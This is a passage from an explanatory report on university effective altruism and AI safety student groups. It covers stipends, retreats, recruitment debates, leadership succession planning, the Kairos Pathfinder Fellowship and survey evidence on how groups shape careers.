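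CEA also paid smaller stipends. *Retrospective* (Pijpers, McCurdy and colleagues, 2023) reports that 104 of the 112 organisers in CEA's autumn 2022 programme for new groups received one. By the time McCurdy replied to the Columbia post, CEA had made stipends opt-in instead of automatic, because it found financial need hard to check. It also held back part of the money until the end of the semester, when it could confirm that organisers had done what it asked. In late 2023, CEA stopped guaranteeing stipends to organisers of new groups because it thought the money could do more good elsewhere. This gave the critics much of what they had asked for, although CEA did not accept their argument that pay distorts what organisers believe.

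### Levin's case for retreats, and why he dropped it

In April 2022, Trevor Levin, who later co-organised HAIST's retreats, argued in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (Levin, 2022) that retreats should be a top priority for university groups, and maybe the top one. He kept meeting people who had accepted the arguments of effective altruism for some time but changed their plans only after a retreat. He thought this was because students are used to discussing ideas in class without applying them to their own lives. He also thought that ambitious students build their identities around their careers, so they need time, long conversations and new friends before they can imagine a different career. In his view, a retreat could bring about this change in a day or two, when it might otherwise take months or years.

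When a reader asked how many retreat participants made significant changes to their plans, Levin guessed, without much confidence, that 5–10% had major shifts in priorities. His example was someone who goes from finding effective altruism a cool way to think about climate policy to being alarmed about existential risk. Harvard's effective altruism group had just held a retreat for about 32 people, which by his estimate took ten to twelve hours to organise. If his guess was right, the retreat would have led to two or three major changes for around five hours of work each, which few other student activities could match. But Harvard's organisers had workshops ready to use, and a policy retreat he ran in Washington took about 35 hours to organise. The reader had found retreats good for making connections but hadn't become much more motivated or ambitious.

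The Columbia post linked to Levin's and described much the same process, but as a danger. It said that people at a retreat are in an unfamiliar place among confident strangers, where they stand out if they disagree and have no time to look up counterarguments. The former president had gone to one three months after discovering effective altruism, came home convinced that AI safety was the most important problem, and took several months to "sober up". McCurdy apologised to him, because he had attended one of CEA's summits. She still thought retreats were valuable, because students rarely get time to think about large questions and can meet people there who have acted on their answers. But she wanted attendees to have other communities to go back to.

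Levin and the former president agree that retreats change people quickly. Whether that is good depends on how much thinking someone has already done. A weekend away may be all a student needs if they accepted the arguments a year ago and have been putting off a decision, but it replaces the thinking for a student who is hearing the arguments for the first time. Levin's main examples were students who had been putting off a decision, but the change he described when he gave his 5–10% guess sounds more like that of a student new to the arguments.

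The guest list matters for the same reason. Levin's post now recommends that most attendees already know a lot about effective altruism. In April 2022, a reader quoted an earlier wording, which asked for many people who were already "on board", including a few who were "at least moderately charismatic".

On 24 August 2023, three weeks after the Columbia post, Levin wrote that he no longer endorsed his argument. He now thought university groups should mainly encourage people to learn a lot and become excellent at things the world needs, which meant offering welcoming places on campus to work and talk. He attributed the change to what he believed had made HAIST successful and to the Columbia post's criticism of retreats. He had been close enough to HAIST to judge. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* thanks him as one of three people without whom the group would not have happened.

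Levin also came to think that retreats cost more than he had realised. He thought any such event should have a theory of change and a specific audience, such as people early in their careers who are interested in AI policy and have never spent time in Washington, and that general bonding for a university group was not enough. He preferred to call the events he had run "workshops" because they had so much content. He still thought groups should consider holding them, depending on their needs and how many people they had to do the work. He never replaced the 5–10% guess with a measurement, so his change of mind is an experienced colleague's opinion and gives organisers little evidence of how often retreats change people.

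### A club or a route into jobs?

In early 2022, when many organisers were considering turning their groups towards AI safety, one critic argued that a student club was the wrong tool. Recent hiring rounds at the AI company Anthropic and the research organisation Redwood Research had drawn about a hundred applicants for each technical post. If fewer than 1% of members could get jobs in the field, the critic said, a club would be hard to keep going and would waste a lot of its organisers' time. The critic wanted organisers to leave their groups and build a recruitment pipeline of central online courses, workshops shared between universities, and training in the skills employers were short of.

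An organiser at Georgia Tech answered that the advertisements for these jobs had almost no firm requirements, so they attracted many people with no real chance. The ratio also describes a single round of hiring. A student whom Redwood rejects may get a job elsewhere, or get in two years later, so the ratio is weak evidence of what share of a club's members will ever work in the field. The organiser noted that general AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get. People also engage more with something local and in person, though the organiser agreed that more groups should advertise the central courses.

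Later figures support both sides. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a club at the University of British Columbia that drew about fifty people into its programmes in its first academic year. Within two years, its founders credited it with at least four people working on AI safety. They admitted that their goals had been too vague to measure well, but four is far more than 1% of fifty. On the other hand, getting into the field has become harder. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. A club that only produces interest adds to this competition.

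The critic's cheaper plan also depends on recruitment. Central courses can teach the material, but someone on campus still has to tell computer science students about them and persuade them to apply.

### Readings first or projects first?

By autumn 2022, another critic wanted to keep the clubs but change what they offered. He had run marketing for Columbia's effective altruism group, whose posters invited students to come and talk about AI. The posters drew applicants, but not the talented machine learning students he wanted. He thought those students wanted to build careers, and he recommended copying a club called ML @ Berkeley. Its fifty members spent fifteen hours a week on courses and projects, and some of the projects became published papers. The club admitted about 7% of applicants and paid no one, including its organisers.

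He suggested that AI safety groups start with technical work, run courses in deep learning, and ask graduate students to supervise projects. Hard assignments would also identify skilled members better than a discussion group can. But the Berkeley club rejects 93% of applicants, so its results are partly due to selection.

An Oxford organiser liked the idea but explained why the group there put research projects after the AGISF readings. Many machine learning students want research experience, so a group that offered it immediately would attract people who mainly hoped to make AI more powerful, and would then train them to do it. Around the same time, a Harvard organiser made a similar case in the comments on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. Many of the students drawn to Harvard's research programme were excited about AI but didn't care much about safety. AGISF's opening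 weeks on safety let them "self-select out" before the technical material. The organiser still saw some value in attracting them, because a few might change their minds.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry about training the wrong people, but dropping out is a crude test of motivation. Some students leave because they don't care about safety, and others because they dislike reading groups or want to write code. Harvard's organisers had regretted leaving the technical material so late. The filter also causes the problem Hawking complained about, because Alice, who cares about the subject but finds the opening arguments weak, leaves in week one along with the people the organisers are glad to lose.

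The critic's own solution was a technical training course before any research, during which organisers could find out how much each student cared about safety. He added that the social atmosphere might influence students most, if members talked about AI risk a lot and invited safety researchers to dinner. This would probably work, but it is close to the social pressure that the former Columbia president complained about a year later. A group could reduce both problems by mixing the two kinds of material from the start and having facilitators answer objections properly, so that fewer people leave out of boredom or frustration.

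Projects also need supervisors. The Harvard organiser thought an hour a week from an experienced mentor was plenty, and Oxford's group ran its student projects with about that much supervision. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* reported that the group's first months had gone pretty well, but the organisers later added that they had changed their thinking significantly and no longer endorsed everything in it.

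### CEA's advice and what groups did

Much of what Hawking and the former Columbia president described goes against CEA's written advice not to lecture participants or push them into particular careers. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada, whose group ran no introductory fellowship and paid nobody, recognised none of the Columbia post's complaints and suggested that only Columbia needed fixing. But a student who had helped restart a club elsewhere reported "an almost identical experience", and nobody has surveyed enough groups to say which experience is typical. A member of CEA's online courses team guessed that the trouble came more from how people treated one another than from the curriculum.

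The guides are still partly open to this criticism because they also favour the most committed members. After an eight-week course, it can be hard to tell a student who is committed to helping others from one who simply agrees with the facilitator. Columbia's president was following a version of the guides' advice when he gave his time to the two participants who had chosen AI safety, and a careful organiser could make the same mistake.

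CEA last updated the pages that favour depth over numbers in October 2023, two months after the Columbia post. The post may not have prompted the changes. Pijpers and colleagues mention that interns had worked on updating the Resource Centre over the summer, and McCurdy had been warning organisers against sales tactics since 2022.

*My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026) continues the argument, contending that CEA's focus on growth has helped make the movement more ideological and less interested in finding out what is true. When CEA tried giving some groups closer support in autumn 2024, the "standout result" it reported was about recruitment. Applications to the groups' introductory fellowships had risen from an average of 14 per group to 32.

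## Leadership succession and outside support, 2024 to 2026

*Student groups should prioritize succession planning*, an essay by an organiser from Yale's effective altruism group, says student groups "fizzle out" more easily than other organisations because they lose about a quarter of their potential members every year, go quiet every summer and rely on leaders who have rarely managed anything before. Those leaders have four or five years at most to learn the job, and they take much of what they learn with them when they graduate. Some groups disband, while others survive in name but stop holding events or hold events that nobody attends.

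### Finding and training the next leader

*What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession* reports two months of research by Antonio Azevedo, working as a contractor for CEA's university groups team. He drew on several interviews with organisers and feedback from CEA's staff and the mentors in its Organizer Support Program (OSP). He has "moderate confidence" in the results, which he calls best guesses. He did not test whether groups that follow his advice last longer.

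Azevedo describes four ways a change of leader goes wrong. Some leaders assume that a keen member will take over, and never plan for it. Others have someone in mind but overestimate how much that person wants the job, or never ask them what they think the group is for. A good successor can also get a poor handover, and reach the autumn freshers' fair without the group's documents or any practice at spending its money. Finally, general advice can miss a problem specific to one university, such as many students going abroad in their third year, just when they would be ready to lead.

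Azevedo's main advice is to start planning for succession 1 to 1.5 years before leaving. The leader should spend time with members who are intrigued but not yet heavily involved, and talk to them about why organising is worthwhile. Once there is a successor, the leader hands over one piece of work at a time, such as the introductory fellowship or the weekly meeting, and meets the successor every week to help. By the last term, the outgoing leader should only be an adviser. Azevedo thinks organisers neglect this period of working together and spend too long designing committee structures.

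For a leader who graduates in June 2028, the advice gives roughly this calendar:

| When | What the leader does |
|---|---|
| December 2026 to March 2027 | Meets members one-to-one, and finds out who is interested and who will be abroad |
| April to June 2027 | Agrees on a successor and discusses what each of them wants the group to achieve |
| Summer 2027 | Writes a handover document, shares accounts and contacts, and plans the autumn with the successor |
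| September to December 2027 | Hands over the fellowship, then the meetings, then the budget, with weekly check-ins |
| January to June 2028 | Advises when asked |

Starting the search a full year before graduation would mean starting by June 2027. That would leave only the summer holiday to find a successor, because Azevedo also wants the handover to run through the leader's last year. Yale's effective altruism group goes further by making its main organiser an adviser for the whole of the last year. In this example, the leader would step down in September 2027 and start the search by September 2026.

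A group that does all this can still lose its next leader. Azevedo found that talented people who could take over an effective altruism group sometimes want to start or join an AI safety group instead, or go straight into a job. He adds that this may not be a loss overall if their work there is more valuable than another year of organising.

AI safety groups can lose people to employers in the same way. According to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a 2026 project to start new groups, it is not uncommon for the best students to go from vaguely interested to a full-time job in six to twelve months. That is shorter than the calendar above, so a leader who prepares only one successor may lose that person before the handover.

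### From CEA's pilot to Pathfinder

Outside mentors and funders can help a group through a change of leader. In 2023, CEA opened OSP to AI safety organisers as a pilot that ran for two semesters. Covarrubias explains in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (2023) that CEA stepped in because nobody else was supporting these groups. CEA then created a role to develop a separate project, which it planned to turn into an independent organisation within about six months.

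Covarrubias expected much of the new support to resemble what CEA already gave effective altruism groups. He planned a mentoring programme based on OSP and a resource centre based on CEA's, and wanted "feature parity" between AI safety groups and effective altruism groups. But AI safety groups also needed technical training and different ways of presenting themselves, and OSP's public identity was closely tied to effective altruism. He therefore wanted a separate name and brand, partly to reach organisers outside the movement.

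The independent organisation was Kairos, founded in mid-2024. It took on two existing programmes, the Fieldbuilder Support Program that Covarrubias had planned and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs newcomers with research mentors. The Fieldbuilder Support Program gave organisers at least three weeks of mentoring, during which they wrote a semester plan. Kairos says it supported organisers at more than 35 universities.

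Most of the money still came from Open Philanthropy. In July 2025, it closed its university group programme and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. It had already passed funding for effective altruism groups to CEA. Open Philanthropy said its view of the groups' value had not changed, but that organisers benefit from more active support than it had given them. Kairos combined funding and mentoring in one programme, the Pathfinder Fellowship.

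Pathfinder gives each group $500 at first and more once the organisers have drafted a budget with their mentor's help. Kairos arranged for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, to hold the money for groups with no legal entity of their own. Organisers spend the money with a capped card, which keeps it out of their personal bank accounts. They also get workshops, a Slack community and a library of dozens of articles on running an AI safety group. Experienced organisers who don't need a mentor can apply for funding only.

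The table compares this with CEA's current terms for OSP. The Pathfinder column also draws on Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor* and *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*.

| | OSP | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Effective altruism groups in universities, cities and countries | University groups on AI safety, policy, security or AI welfare |
| Mentoring | At least three one-hour calls, with regular check-ins recommended | Three weekly one-hour calls to begin with |
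| Group expenses | Separate application to CEA | Included |
| Pay for organisers | None | Stipends for some graduate students |
| Knowledge expected | At least 20 hours spent on effective altruism's ideas | Enough to explain the main risks of AI to a beginner |
| Required activity | An introductory fellowship or similar | None specified |

The mentoring is much the same, as Pathfinder's origins would suggest. The main difference for organisers is that Pathfinder offers mentoring and funding through one application. Its terms mention stipends only for graduate students, whereas Open Philanthropy's fellowship once paid undergraduates at rates some of them found embarrassing. An AI safety group can also qualify for Pathfinder without running a reading course, while CEA advises organisers who are unsure they have time to run a fellowship to skip OSP and run something smaller.

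For autumn 2026, applications closed on 14 June for OSP and on 28 July for Pathfinder. Kairos asks each organiser to apply to Pathfinder individually and recommends that all of a group's main organisers do so (*Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, 2026). If the dates stay similar, a leader who has found a successor by June can have that person apply the same summer, so that the successor starts the year with their own mentor.

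Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and that Kairos has received a grant of $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Only part of the grant is for student groups. Kairos also runs SPAR, the Global Challenges Project workshops and a residency for people who want to do non-research work, and it plans an incubator for new organisations. It had three staff in January 2026 and twelve when it announced the grant. A new groups team will pay regional organisers to look after several groups each, and will support more student-run events.

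One reader of the announcement thought Kairos was taking on too many new directions at once. Another asked how it would avoid training people who end up helping AI companies move faster, which had also worried Stanford's and Harvard's organisers in 2022. A university group organiser answered that Kairos screens applicants for their motives, and that training one person who makes AI more capable for each one who makes it safer would probably still be worthwhile, because far fewer people work on safety. The reader who had asked was unconvinced, and wanted a programme that encourages people to leave if they think they are making things worse.

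### Recruiting founders

Pathfinder helps people who have already decided to run a group, while the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, looks for students who have not thought of it. By the initiative's count, only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group. Its two leaders, who founded groups at their own universities, ask for referrals, hold twenty-minute calls with possible founders and offer advice. They are also considering sending experienced organisers to do some of the early work, because the students best suited to start a group are often busy.

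The initiative lists 36 priority universities, including the University of Southern California. An organiser there had described an active programme in the comments on Harvard's 2022 update. If the list is accurate and the university still needs a founder, that group has probably lapsed, as one would expect from the succession research.

The initiative's founders are assuming that capable students are put off by what it takes to start a group, or haven't considered it. That may be true of some, but a student persuaded to found a group could also turn out like Azevedo's reluctant successors, who accept the job without really wanting it. The number of groups still running after their founders leave would be a better measure of success than the number founded.

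### What organisers of 13 groups thought

In the summer of 2024, organisers from 13 AI safety groups pooled what they had learned. Seven groups wrote accounts of their work. About fifteen organisers then met at a workshop, voted on 21 claims and discussed eight of them, favouring the controversial ones. They described their conclusions as rough early guesses. These are some of the votes, including a few half-votes:

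| Claim | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Participants should do the reading during sessions | 9 | 2 |
| Introductory courses should accept fewer than half of applicants | 9 | 2 |
| Advertising should mention catastrophic risks | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, even if that means sounding gloomy | 3.5 | 8 |
| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| It is fine to share socials with the effective altruism club | 3.5 | 9 |
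| Introductory courses should include practical work such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |
| Research projects are a good next step after the course | 7 | 5 |
| Groups should not change the AI Safety Fundamentals readings much | 6.5 | 6 |

All of them wanted socials every week or two and members-only events. They also agreed that a group should add programmes only once its first few are running well. Many groups still set the reading as homework, but the organisers with the strongest views preferred Harvard's method of reading in the meeting.

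Organisers were most evenly split on the readings and on research. Groups that had run their own research projects reported mixed success at best, and several organisers preferred to send members to outside programmes such as SPAR. That preference fits the advice Harvard's organisers had given to groups without experienced mentors.

The vote for selective courses fits the evidence less well. Yale's interview scores had not predicted who would stay involved, and the organisers offered no contrary results. Their idea for the application form was better. They thought it should take at least fifteen minutes, so that students who are only mildly curious don't finish it.

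In the two votes on advertising, nearly everyone wanted to be open about catastrophic risk, but most opposed telling students the full extent of their pessimism. The second claim combined honesty with pessimism, so people who voted against it did not necessarily want to mislead anyone. Still, the result won't reassure people who already think these groups put recruitment first.

### If there is little time left

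The organisers also agreed that graduate students are hard to attract. A proposal written after the next such workshop, in January 2025, still made them a priority. It was based on forecasts that AI might soon be able to do nearly all the remote work that people now do, including one that gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2027. If so, human safety researchers would be largely obsolete before a student who needs five years of training could contribute.

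The proposal therefore advised groups to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could do useful work within two or three years. It recommended selective training programmes and small gatherings over large events, and more attention to AI governance, which the author thought students could learn faster. It also advised organisers already doing good research not to give it up to run a club. It still recommended a succession plan, because the forecasts might be wrong and finding a successor for a group is much easier than restarting one that has closed.

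A commenter replied that people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work, so undergraduates may be the better choice over a two-year period. The author found this encouraging, since undergraduates are also easier to involve.

Readers resumed the argument in the comments on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). One guessed that half the people who took up AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers, and favored putting less effort into recruiting beginners. Another answered that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the risks, so falling behind at research matters less. A further reply was that some university students had gone from first getting involved to doing useful work in under a year.

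Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to have an impact, and worried that this was too slow. It now estimates five to nine months and is expanding its work with student groups as a result. For Pathfinder, "most promising" means roughly the top 30% of participants, so the estimate is a poor guide to how long an ordinary group member would take. The estimate is short partly because some people take what Kairos calls highly risky steps, such as dropping out of university. The average doesn't account for the harm to those for whom these steps go badly.

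### How much do groups change careers?

The Seeding Initiative justifies its work partly with a 2023 survey in which university groups were the most common influence on people's careers. Open Philanthropy ran the survey, and Bergal, who works on the team that funds these groups, published the results. The team asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences on their careers were most important, without giving them a list to choose from. Eighty-two people, or 25%, named a university group. The careers charity 80,000 Hours came second with 66, and effective altruism conferences third with 38.

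Bergal acknowledges several weaknesses. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit people into the field, and knowing who was asking may have led respondents to think of projects Open Philanthropy had funded. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. Few AI safety groups existed for most of that period, so many respondents were probably thinking of effective altruism groups.

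First place also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It put all university groups in one category but counted each writer separately. The writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, William MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander have 101 mentions in total. Some people may have named more than one of these writers, so neither this total nor the ranking shows whether writing or groups influenced more people.

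The survey's bigger limitation for an organiser deciding whether to start a group is that everyone in it was already in the field or close to it. Many of them credit a university group, which is good evidence that groups matter to some careers. But the survey cannot show how many students joined a group and then did something else, or how many of the 82 would have entered the field without one.

Bergal also collected accounts from people in the field, which she says she cherry-picked to some extent. Adam Kaufman thinks he owes his job at Redwood Research partly to a conversation in a hot tub at a retreat run by Harvard's and MIT's groups. Such accounts show how a group might help someone, but they don't measure how often this happens. The endorsements on the support programmes' websites are weaker evidence still. CEA's page for OSP and Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* both carry nearly the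 same quotation from João, an organiser in Brazil, who estimates that his group would have been about five times less impactful without the programme.

Kairos used an AI agent to search for former participants in full-time AI safety jobs, checked each case by hand, and found about 80. It calls this a conservative estimate and believes its programmes caused a large fraction of these moves, partly because many of the people had taken part in no other programme. But the count covers both SPAR and Pathfinder, so it doesn't measure results for student groups alone. Kairos had trained more than 600 people by late 2025, so the count includes at most about 13% of its participants, though the recent ones have had little time to find jobs.

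*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent figure from a single group, with more than fifteen members reported to have got AI safety roles in one academic year. Khire, yix and colleagues call it an outlier year, so a new group shouldn't plan on matching it. They advise other groups to look deliberately for talent in the introductory fellowship and invest heavily in it.

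Groups could collect better evidence without much expense. An organiser could keep a list of everyone who applied to the introductory course, including those who were turned away or dropped out, and ask them two years later what they are doing. The group will probably have a different leader by then, so the list would need to be part of the handover.
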